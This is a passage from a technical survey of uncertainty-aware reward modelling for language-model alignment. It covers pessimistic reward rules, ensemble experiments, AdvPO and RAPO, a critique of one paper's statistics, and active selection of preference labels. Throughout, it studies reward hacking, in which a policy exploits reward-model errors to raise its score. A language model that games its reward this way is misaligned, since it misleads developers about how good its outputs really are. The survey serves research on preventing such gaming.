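The randomness of the two labels cancels on average, so the expected value of the product is the squared error of the prediction. If the uncertainty estimates are right, the average product over many pairs should equal the average epistemic variance, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]$. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is about 0.005, which is small enough to distinguish a typical error of 0.2 (0.04 when squared) from one of 0.1 (0.01 when squared). Testing one group of pairs with low estimated uncertainty and another with high would take 10,000 judgments, two for each of the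 2,500 pairs in each group. At five minutes per judgment, as Gleave and Irving assumed, this is about five months of full-time work for one person.

The test pairs should include responses from an optimized policy, because developers most need to trust the scores of those responses. Reweighting old test data can't replace these pairs. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains, reweighting is valid only if people would judge the same pair as they did before and the old data already contain pairs like the new ones. Optimization tends to violate the second condition by producing responses unlike those in the old data.

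Errors in the predicted margin are easier to detect when an optimized response is paired with responses of similar predicted quality. The logistic curve is steep there, so an error of 1 in the margin changes the preference probability by about 23 percentage points. When the predicted margin is 5, the same error changes the probability by only about one point, which 2,500 pairs could not detect.

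## Optimizing a language model under reward uncertainty

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate for each score can use it while optimizing the policy. The usual method, pessimism, lowers the reward for a response when the reward model is uncertain about it. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning need only one number per response, so the developer can replace the original score with the lowered one without changing the rest of the procedure.

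### A gold reward model in place of people

Testing pessimism requires measuring true quality throughout optimization, and paying people to judge every new response would cost too much. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a cheaper design in 2022. A large "gold" reward model labels the preference comparisons in place of people. The researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels and optimize a policy only against that smaller model. Because the gold model can score any response, they can plot "true" quality at every stage.

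*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that overoptimization occurred in the 2022 experiments regardless of the size of the smaller model and its dataset, although larger models and more data reduced it.

The design treats the gold model's errors as the truth. If both reward models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. The design also leaves out disagreement between people, because a single gold model gives consistent scores.

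### Three ways to combine five scores

For an ensemble of $K$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, three rules are common:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\bar r,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_k r_k,\qquad r_{\text{pen}}=\bar r-\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

The first is the ordinary average. The second, worst-case optimization, uses the lowest score. The third subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$ that the developer chooses. Applied to the two responses from the earlier ensemble example, with $\gamma=0.5$, they give:

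| | Response A (1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0) | Response B (4.0, 4.0, 3.5, −1.0, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Worst case | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Variance-penalized | 1.998 | −0.55 |

The mean rule scores A and B equally, while the other two rules score A much higher. Under the variance penalty, B would need a mean of about 4.5 to match A.

The worst-case rule has no weight to tune, and it avoids overrating a response as long as at least one ensemble member does not overrate it. But it gives lower scores as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.9 below. The variance penalty's weakness is that the right $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Both rules also need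 scores with a common zero point, as explained earlier.

### Tests with small reward models in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared the three rules using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Most experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

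For best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU hours. The researchers could then estimate the result for every smaller $n$ from the same responses. They sorted the $N$ responses to a prompt by the small model's score and computed

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gold score of the response in position $i$, counting from the lowest. The fraction is the probability that this response has the highest score in a random sample of $n$.

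At $n=12{,}500$, the ensembles improved the gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. These figures come from the end of a very long search, after the single models had overoptimized. The difference would be smaller for a developer who stopped at the best $n$ for a single model. With the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, however, the developer would not have needed to know where to stop, because these rules showed no overoptimization at any $n$. Yang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from penalizing a single small model's Laplace estimate.

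Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. The variance penalty also kept the policy closer to responses on which the ensemble members agreed. With this penalty and noisy labels, the variance between members rose by only about 20 percent during training, compared with a 2.5-fold rise under the mean rule.

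The benefit persisted with larger reward models and with more data. Even with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy, the cautious rules improved on a single model. However, random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle because, like the mistakes of careless annotators, they have no pattern and don't lead all its members to learn the same false preference.

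### One formula behind the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from a single principle. Let $p$ be the developer's probability distribution over the true reward of a response. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

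Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]}.$$

The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, and shifts more of it when $\beta$ is small. To find the minimum, note that $\log(Q^*/p)$ equals $-r/\beta-\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and averaging under $Q^*$ gives the cost, whose first term cancels the expected reward. What remains is

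$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Let $p$ give each of response B's five scores a probability of 0.2, and set $\beta=1$. The adversary then puts 61 percent of the probability on the score of −1.0 and 37 percent on the score of −0.5. The expected reward falls to −0.74, the penalty for the shift is 0.86, and the effective reward is their sum, 0.12.

As $\beta$ grows, shifting probability becomes too expensive, $Q^*$ approaches $p$, and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put everything on the lowest score, and the formula approaches the worst-case rule. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

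$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. The variance penalty is then exact, with a weight of $\gamma=1/(2\beta)$.

Response B's scores are far from normal, since three members like it and two don't. The normal version can therefore differ greatly from the exact formula:

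| $\beta$ | Exact formula for B | Normal version for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −1.19 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −29.9 |

The normal version here uses the sample variance, which divides by $K-1$, so it gives −1.19 at $\beta=1$, whereas the earlier variance penalty, with the same weight of 0.5, gave −0.55. An effective reward of −1.19 is below every member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value. A value slightly below the minimum is defensible, since five members are only a sample and a sixth might score B lower still, but −29.9 is absurd for scores between −1 and 4.

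They still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of skew and higher terms. With few members, the exact formula also tends to give too high a reward on average, because a small sample often misses the worst possibilities.

The formula also removes the need to tune $\gamma$, but only if the adversary's $\beta$ equals the policy's $\beta$, which is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the training objective. The two serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues set them equal only for simplicity. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 from the 2023 experiments, the formula would set $\gamma$ to 50, while *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used weights such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned weight may compensate for variance estimates that are too large or too small.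 Their paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that $1/(2\beta)$ works better in training than a tuned weight.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

A different starting point gives the same formula with the signs reversed:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This version treats $e^{r/\beta}$, after a suitable shift of the rewards, as the probability that a response is optimal. It averages that probability over the plausible rewards and then applies Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. The exponential weights high rewards most heavily, so uncertainty now raises the effective reward. At $\beta=1$, response B has an effective reward of 3.36, above its mean of 2.0.

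Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A or B. With $\beta=1$, the optimistic policy writes B almost four times as often as A, while the pessimistic policy writes A about 6.5 times as often as B. A policy trained on the mean reward writes A and B equally often.

The algebra allows either version, so the choice depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should use neither, because the expected reward depends only on the posterior mean, as shown earlier. The optimistic version instead averages the exponential of the reward. Hahami and colleagues describe it as the right Bayesian answer if one accepts that definition of optimality and isn't concerned about robustness. They choose pessimism to limit reward hacking, in which training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Optimism makes more sense when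 someone will label the policy's responses, because the reward model can learn from labels on the uncertain ones.

### What pessimism guarantees with partial coverage

Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan gave pessimism a theoretical basis in 2023. They showed that, for linear rewards, a policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward can fail even when a pessimistic policy does well. The pessimistic policy only needs data that cover the responses of a good policy.

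A short argument shows why. Let $f_\pi$ be the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s responses minus that of some baseline responses, so that the policy's true advantage over the baseline is $\theta^\top f_\pi$. Suppose the true weights lie within a confidence region around the estimate $\hat\theta$, defined by

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le b^2,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the information matrix and $b$ sets the size of the region. The lowest advantage that any weights in the region allow is

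$$\underline V(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top f_\pi-b\sqrt{f_\pi^\top\Lambda^{-1}f_\pi}.$$

A pessimistic developer picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\underline V$. Its true advantage is at least $\underline V(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $\underline V(\pi)$ for any rival $\pi$. The rival's true advantage can exceed $\underline V(\pi)$ by at most twice the penalty, so $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi$ by at most

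$$2b\sqrt{f_\pi^\top\Lambda^{-1}f_\pi}.$$

The only uncertainty in this bound is about the rival policy. The corresponding bound for a policy that maximizes the estimated reward also includes uncertainty about that policy, and optimization can make this uncertainty very large.

In the two-feature example, 100 comparisons that differed only in accuracy gave $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(26,1)$. With $b=2$, the pessimistic policy is at most 0.78 worse than a rival that exceeds the baseline by 1 in accuracy. If the rival instead exceeds the baseline by 1 in formality, the bound is 4, which guarantees little.

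In the earlier formality example, the trained weight was 1 and the true weight was −0.5, so ordinary optimization raised formality by 0.9 and lowered the true reward by 0.45. For policies that change only formality, the pessimistic value of an increase of 0.9 is $0.9-2\times0.9=-0.9$. The pessimistic policy therefore leaves formality unchanged and avoids the loss. But if the true weight had been 1, it would have forgone a gain of 0.9.

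The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is linear in the features and the confidence region contains the true weights. As with a frozen embedding, the penalty misses any difference between responses that the features don't capture.

### Penalizing the policy as a whole

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of worst-case reasoning into a training algorithm called AdvPO. While the policy maximizes the reward, an adversary chooses the reward model's last-layer weights within a confidence region to minimize the policy's estimated reward. The adversary's best choice has a closed form, so training doesn't need a second network. That choice subtracts the same kind of square-root term as above from the reward, with last-layer embeddings in place of the two features.

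In AdvPO, unlike the earlier rules, the adversary chooses one set of weights for the whole policy. A variance penalty assumes the worst case for each response separately, even if no single reward function could make all of them bad at once. Suppose half of a policy's responses are more formal than the baseline by 1, and the other half are less formal by 1. A variance penalty lowers the reward of every response, because the weight on formality is unknown. For the policy as a whole, the effects of formality cancel whatever the weight is, so AdvPO applies no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

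AdvPO also compares the policy's responses with reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Without this comparison, the adversary could choose weights that give low rewards to all responses, including the reference ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimate using a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with a policy and a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. They recorded responses every ten steps of reinforcement learning. The estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between the gold model's scores and the reward model's. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries.

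However, their formula for the information matrix adds up the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses separately instead of using their differences, so it can treat a feature as well covered even if no comparison tested it. Suppose all 200 responses in the 100 accuracy comparisons have a formality of 1, and half have an accuracy of 0.5 and half −0.5. With a unit prior, the separate sum gives formality an entry of 201 in the matrix, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the formality weight. The standard deviation should still be 1, because the two responses in each comparison are equally formal.

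Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies using GPT-4 together with human labelling. The table gives AdvPO's results against three alternatives, including PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| AdvPO against | Assistant: wins / ties / losses | Summaries: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
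| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

On summaries, much of the advantage over ordinary PPO came from the reference responses. The lead falls from 57 points to 16 in the second row, where both methods had the same references, so that row best isolates the effect of the adversary. The rounding of the percentages suggests about 200 assistant comparisons and 100 summary comparisons. If so, neither lead in the second row is clearly beyond chance on its own, though both are in the same direction.

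### Lowering the risk of ending up worse

A developer may care less about the average result than about the chance of making a language model worse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* defines risk as the probability that the optimized policy has a true expected reward no higher than the reference model's. The paper assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with a known variance. It then limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy $\pi_0$ by the constraint

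$$(\pi-\pi_0)^\top\Sigma\,(\pi-\pi_0)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the variances. Changing the probability of a response uses up more of the allowance if its reward is uncertain. The paper proves that this constraint carries no more risk than an unweighted one of suitably matched size.

To measure risk, the researchers trained 80 policies with each method. In one test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using an ensemble of ten reward models, and used a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the gold standard. The share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29 to 5 percent, while the average reward did not change significantly.

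The other tests are less informative. In them, a large language model gave each response an interval, such as 40 to 60, for how a diverse population might rate it. Training used rewards drawn at random from this interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. These rewards were therefore unbiased, and their spread represented disagreement between people rather than ignorance about the reward.

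The two methods also differed in the strength of their KL penalty. The ordinary method used a coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware method multiplied the penalty by each response's variance. A response with an interval of width 20 has a variance of 33, so its penalty was 33 times as strong. Some of the stability may have come from a heavier penalty overall. The researchers could have checked this by giving the ordinary method the same average penalty.

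Banerjee and colleagues, the same group, prove a stronger result that also allows correlated errors. Among all constraints of this quadratic form, the one weighted by the covariance of the reward errors has the lowest risk, provided that the policy stays very close to the reference. For a language model, the permitted distance is vanishingly small, because it depends on the probability of the least likely response. Their practical algorithm, RAPO (risk-aware policy optimization), therefore keeps the usual KL constraint and changes the reward to

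$$S(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $R$ is the ensemble's score, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $c_x$ is an average of the scores for that prompt, weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. Without $c_x$, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would change which response came first.

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted average is 1.06, and the new rewards are 0.5, 3.8 and −4.2. The second response overtakes the first because its advantage is much more certain. This resembles the shrinkage described earlier, which multiplies a score by its reliability. When the noise is large compared with real differences in quality, reliability is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, and the two corrections nearly agree. They differ for very precise scores, where halving an already tiny variance barely changes the posterior mean but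 doubles the reward under RAPO.

Banerjee and colleagues trained two policies with an ensemble of 20 reward models, each built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as the 2023 experiments. The table shows the probability of ending up worse than the reference:

| Policy and allowed distance from the reference | Ordinary PPO | Variance penalty ($\gamma=0.1$) | RAPO |
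|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

RAPO's advantage was largest on the bigger policy, which ordinary PPO often made worse. The measure counts how often a policy improves, not by how much, so a method that reliably produces tiny gains would also score well.

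The variance penalty gave nearly the same results as ordinary PPO, which is surprising given the 2023 results. Banerjee and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.1$ because it had worked best in the earlier study, but the right weight depends on the scale of an ensemble's scores, and 0.1 may have been too small here. A larger weight isn't always safer. In their simulations with up to 100 possible responses, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from about 17 to 29 percent with 50 responses and from 20 to 33 percent with 100. A good response can have an uncertain reward, and a heavy variance penalty moves the policy towards well-understood responses even when they are mediocre.

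### Lost improvements and shared errors

The simulations illustrate the most common objection to pessimism, that it sacrifices real improvements. If no comparison covers a new style of answer, a variance penalty applies equally whether people would love the style or hate it. The policy will avoid it in both cases, and if it never produces such answers, ordinary data collection from the policy won't correct the mistake.

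The experiments suggest that this drawback is often small when the penalty is moderate. The 2023 study found no notable loss from combining a cautious rule with a small KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues used their last-layer estimate to penalize each response separately, and the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO by 33.5 to 27 percent on assistant replies and by 50 to 30 percent on summaries. But these tests compare average quality on familiar kinds of prompts, so they would probably miss a rare but valuable new kind of answer.

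Pessimism also can't correct the errors that ensemble members share, which Eisenstein and colleagues saw policies exploit, because the members don't disagree about them. A KL penalty can still help, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. This may be why the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its starting point than in best-of-$n$ sampling. But a KL penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones.

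### Can conservative training backfire?

A more recent objection is that caution at one stage of training can cause harm at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on a fixed preference dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), using three values of the coefficient $\beta$, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the model near the reference. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

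They report that the most conservative version, which had the highest $\beta$, showed the most reward hacking. Their damage measure was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They propose that a high $\beta$ makes the model's responses less varied, which pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable.

The experiment varied the distance from a reference model. In the second stage, every version maximized the mean of the ensemble with no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment did not test pessimism about uncertain rewards. The KL penalty in that stage also differed across the three versions, because its coefficient was proportional to the same $\beta$. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conservative first-stage training from that of the later penalty.

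The evidence for the pattern itself is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation across three points with $p<0.05$, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the p-value can't be that low. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the reward models' average score and the true accuracy by the absolute values of their starting points, subtracts the normalized accuracy from the normalized score, and adds up only the positive differences. In the lowest-$\beta$ run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so a starting accuracy of zero followed by an accuracy of about 36 percent would produce a difference of that size. If that is what happened, any correct answer in that run made the difference so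 negative that the measure counted no damage at that step, which could explain why the run had the lowest total. By the paper's definition, a negative difference means that the normalized accuracy exceeded the normalized score, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as showing that the reward models overestimated performance.

Several measurements contradict the proposed mechanism. The entropy of the models' outputs was almost the same at all three values of $\beta$ before reinforcement learning, and rose slightly during reinforcement learning for the most conservative version. The paper's proof implies that a higher $\beta$ raises entropy or leaves it unchanged, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The most conservative version's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data. Only the ensemble's disagreement changed in the predicted direction,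 with the average standard deviation rising from 1.80 to 2.09.

The concern could still be correct, since a reward model may be unreliable even close to the reference model. To test whether uncertainty penalties make later hacking worse, researchers would have to vary the penalty while holding the later KL coefficient fixed, repeat each run with several seeds, and report raw accuracy alongside the learned score. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three seeds and five to eight values of $\beta$ for future work.

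## Choosing which comparisons to label

Pessimism keeps a policy away from responses whose rewards are uncertain, including ones that people would have liked. A developer who can still collect labels can instead ask annotators about those responses. Active learning means choosing the comparisons whose labels should improve the reward model the most.

The developer repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate responses to each prompt in a batch.
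2. An ensemble or another uncertainty-aware reward model scores the candidates, and the developer computes the epistemic uncertainty about each pair.
3. Annotators judge the pair whose label should be most informative.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, which changes the uncertainty estimates for the next batch.

A developer who already has a pool of response pairs can skip generating responses. Generating new ones gives far more choice, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs and 100 candidates form 4,950.

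### Why even odds are a poor guide

Suppose a developer uses uncertainty sampling, which favours predictions near 0.5, and the five members of an ensemble make these predictions for three pairs:

| Pair | Predicted probabilities | Mean | Variance | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Disputed | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.094 | 0.21 |
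| Clear winner | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 0.0007 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the near-tie. The ensemble members all predict close to even odds for that pair already, so labelling it barely changes their predictions, and uncertainty sampling picks similar pairs in the next round. Selecting by variance or by expected information, which is the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ from the entropy decomposition, picks the disputed pair instead, where the members' predictions differ.

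Even odds do have some value. Under the Laplace approximation, one label on a pair whose margin has standard deviation $s$ provides about

$$\tfrac12\log(1+w\,s^2), \qquad w=p(1-p),$$

nats of information, and $w$ is highest at $p=0.5$. An even match with $s=1$ provides about 0.1 nats, but one with $s=0.06$ provides only about 0.0005. Uncertainty sampling considers only $w$. A rule that considered only $s$ could waste labels too. If the margin is 6 and $s$ is 1.2, the label provides less than 0.01 nats because annotators will almost certainly choose the favourite.

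*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives an example prompt that asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The reward model had not yet seen any labels, so it could not have learned that the first pair was a tie. Presumably the two answers had nearly identical embeddings, so every member of the ensemble scored them alike.

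### Selection rules

The rules differ most when some candidates are clearly bad. Suppose an ensemble scores four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| C | −6.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| D | −2.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −3.4 |

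**Maximum variance** picks the pair on which the members' preference probabilities vary most. Paul Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose queries in 2017, and *RewardUQ* cites their work among the origins of both reward-model ensembles and active learning for alignment. In this example, the variance is 0.19 for C and D and 0.11 for A and B, so the rule picks C and D, and the label would show which of these two bad responses is worse.

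**Information gain** replaces the variance with the mutual information. It also picks C and D.

**Thompson sampling** draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response that member ranks first. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) explains the general method as acting as if one plausible hypothesis were true. A comparison needs two responses, so *double* Thompson sampling keeps drawing members until one ranks a different response first. Members 1 and 2 rank B first and the others rank A first, so annotators always compare A with B. If a fifth response scored 1.8 with every member, a rule based on mean scores would compare it with A, but double Thompson sampling would still compare A with B because no member would rank the fifth response first.

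**Optimism** ranks responses by an upper bound, the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, B's bound is 3.7 and A's is 2.1, so the rule selects B for labeling.

### Optimism before labelling, pessimism after

An optimistic rule adds the uncertainty to the score, and a pessimistic policy subtracts it, like the two effective rewards that Hahami and colleagues derive.

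Both can be right because a mistake has different consequences in each case. If annotators dislike B, the developer has used one label and learned to avoid similar responses, but if policy optimization favours B and B is bad, the policy may write responses like it to many users. The distinction is less clear when the annotators are ordinary users of a deployed system, because exploration then exposes them to the uncertain responses.

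Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, use both signs in one algorithm. With $u_t(x,y)$ and $\ell_t(x,y)$ as the upper and lower bounds in round $t$, the algorithm picks the prompt with the largest

$$\max_y u_t(x,y)-\max_y \ell_t(x,y).$$

It then picks the response with the highest upper bound and compares it with a random one. After the last round, it returns the response with the highest lower bound from any round.

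For the scores above, the highest upper bound is B's 3.7 and the highest lower bound is A's 1.9, a gap of 1.8. If the reward model were certain about B and scored it below A, the gap would almost disappear, however uncertain C and D remained. The algorithm therefore chooses prompts on which the best achievable reward is uncertain. With these scores, it would ask annotators about B but return A if labelling stopped.

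Mehta and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of labels. Their bounds concern the probability that a response beats a random alternative, which they acknowledge is a poor measure for language because almost anything beats a random string of words.

Their language-model version estimates uncertainty with dropout and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In experiments with limited labels on models of up to 8 billion parameters, they report gains of more than 13 percent over baseline methods. But the spread of dropout's predictions does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate, so a rule based on it could keep choosing the kinds of comparisons that annotators have already judged many times.

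### Experiments with new responses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several rules for choosing which responses to compare, using prompts from a public dataset of assistant conversations. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen embedding selected two, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the annotator. To measure progress, the researchers had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 responses and recorded how often the simulated annotator preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

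Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that used a single reward model without uncertainty. Maximum variance did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that this rule collected information even when it did not help to find good responses, as in the comparison of C with D.

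They also checked the ensemble's uncertainty by measuring the probability it gave to several labels jointly. If half the members predict a 0.9 probability that an annotator will choose the first response and half predict 0.1, the average is 0.5. But the ensemble gives two independent annotators a 41 percent chance of both choosing the first response, whereas a single model that predicts 0.5 gives 25 percent. The ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting labels jointly.

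The larger study by Asghari and colleagues used a language model with 9 billion parameters and an ensemble of 100 heads. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses and a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the pair with the highest variance. The reward model and the policy were updated after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000.

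Only part of that tenfold saving came from choosing the queries. Another version also updated both models continuously but picked two of the 16 responses at random for labeling, and it too did much better than offline training. Continuous updating may also explain why maximum variance worked well here, since an improving policy produces fewer candidates as bad as C and D. The paper reports no comparison with double Thompson sampling, so this explanation is untested.

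Asghari and colleagues also project that one million selected labels would match one billion ordinary ones, a thousandfold saving. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 prompts available for training. They fit both win-rate curves with the formula $1-0.5(n/a)^{-b}$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for active learning as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold.

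In both studies, the same simulator provided the labels and evaluated the final responses. The results show that active learning needs fewer queries to produce responses that the simulator rates highly, but people might not prefer those responses.

### Experiments with fixed pairs

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used real human labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained an ensemble of small networks on features from a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. Choosing pairs by information gain alone was no better than choosing them at random. Only about 70 percent of the prompts in each batch were distinct, because the rule scored all pairs before any label in the batch could change the estimates.

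Melo and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus for prompts in sparsely sampled regions of the embedding space and updates it after each selection. The combined rule needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68 percent fewer on news summaries, which were unlike the training data. The saving on Reddit was similar with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They warn that the bonus could favour nonsensical prompts if these are spread out in the embedding space. They did not test whether the labels produced a better policy.

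Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, instead pick the prompt and pair whose margin has the largest standard deviation under the inverse information matrix. To show that random prompts can be inadequate, they construct a case in which only one prompt tests a particular direction. With a million prompts and 10,000 random queries, the chance of including that prompt is 1 percent, and a policy trained without it chooses the wrong response there. The proof measures loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all million prompts would be negligible.

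In a test on film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5 percent of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, selected by the researchers' rule, was more accurate than one trained on 40 percent selected at random. A sentiment classifier assigned every label, so there was no disagreement between annotators. In a second test, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2,000 labels for each method, the policy trained on actively selected comparisons beat the one trained on random ones 60 to 40. The researchers had built a training set in which over half the pairs were close in quality, expecting random selection to do badly on it.

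Their practical algorithm also scores a whole batch with one fixed matrix, so near-duplicates can fill the batch. It could avoid this by updating the matrix after each selection, without waiting for labels, because its simplified matrix depends only on which pairs it has selected. D-optimal design, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists among recent approaches, picks the comparisons that most increase the matrix's determinant. In the earlier example with 100 accuracy comparisons, another accuracy comparison would raise the determinant by 1 percent, while a formality comparison would raise it by 25 percent.

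### Informative pairs and useful training data

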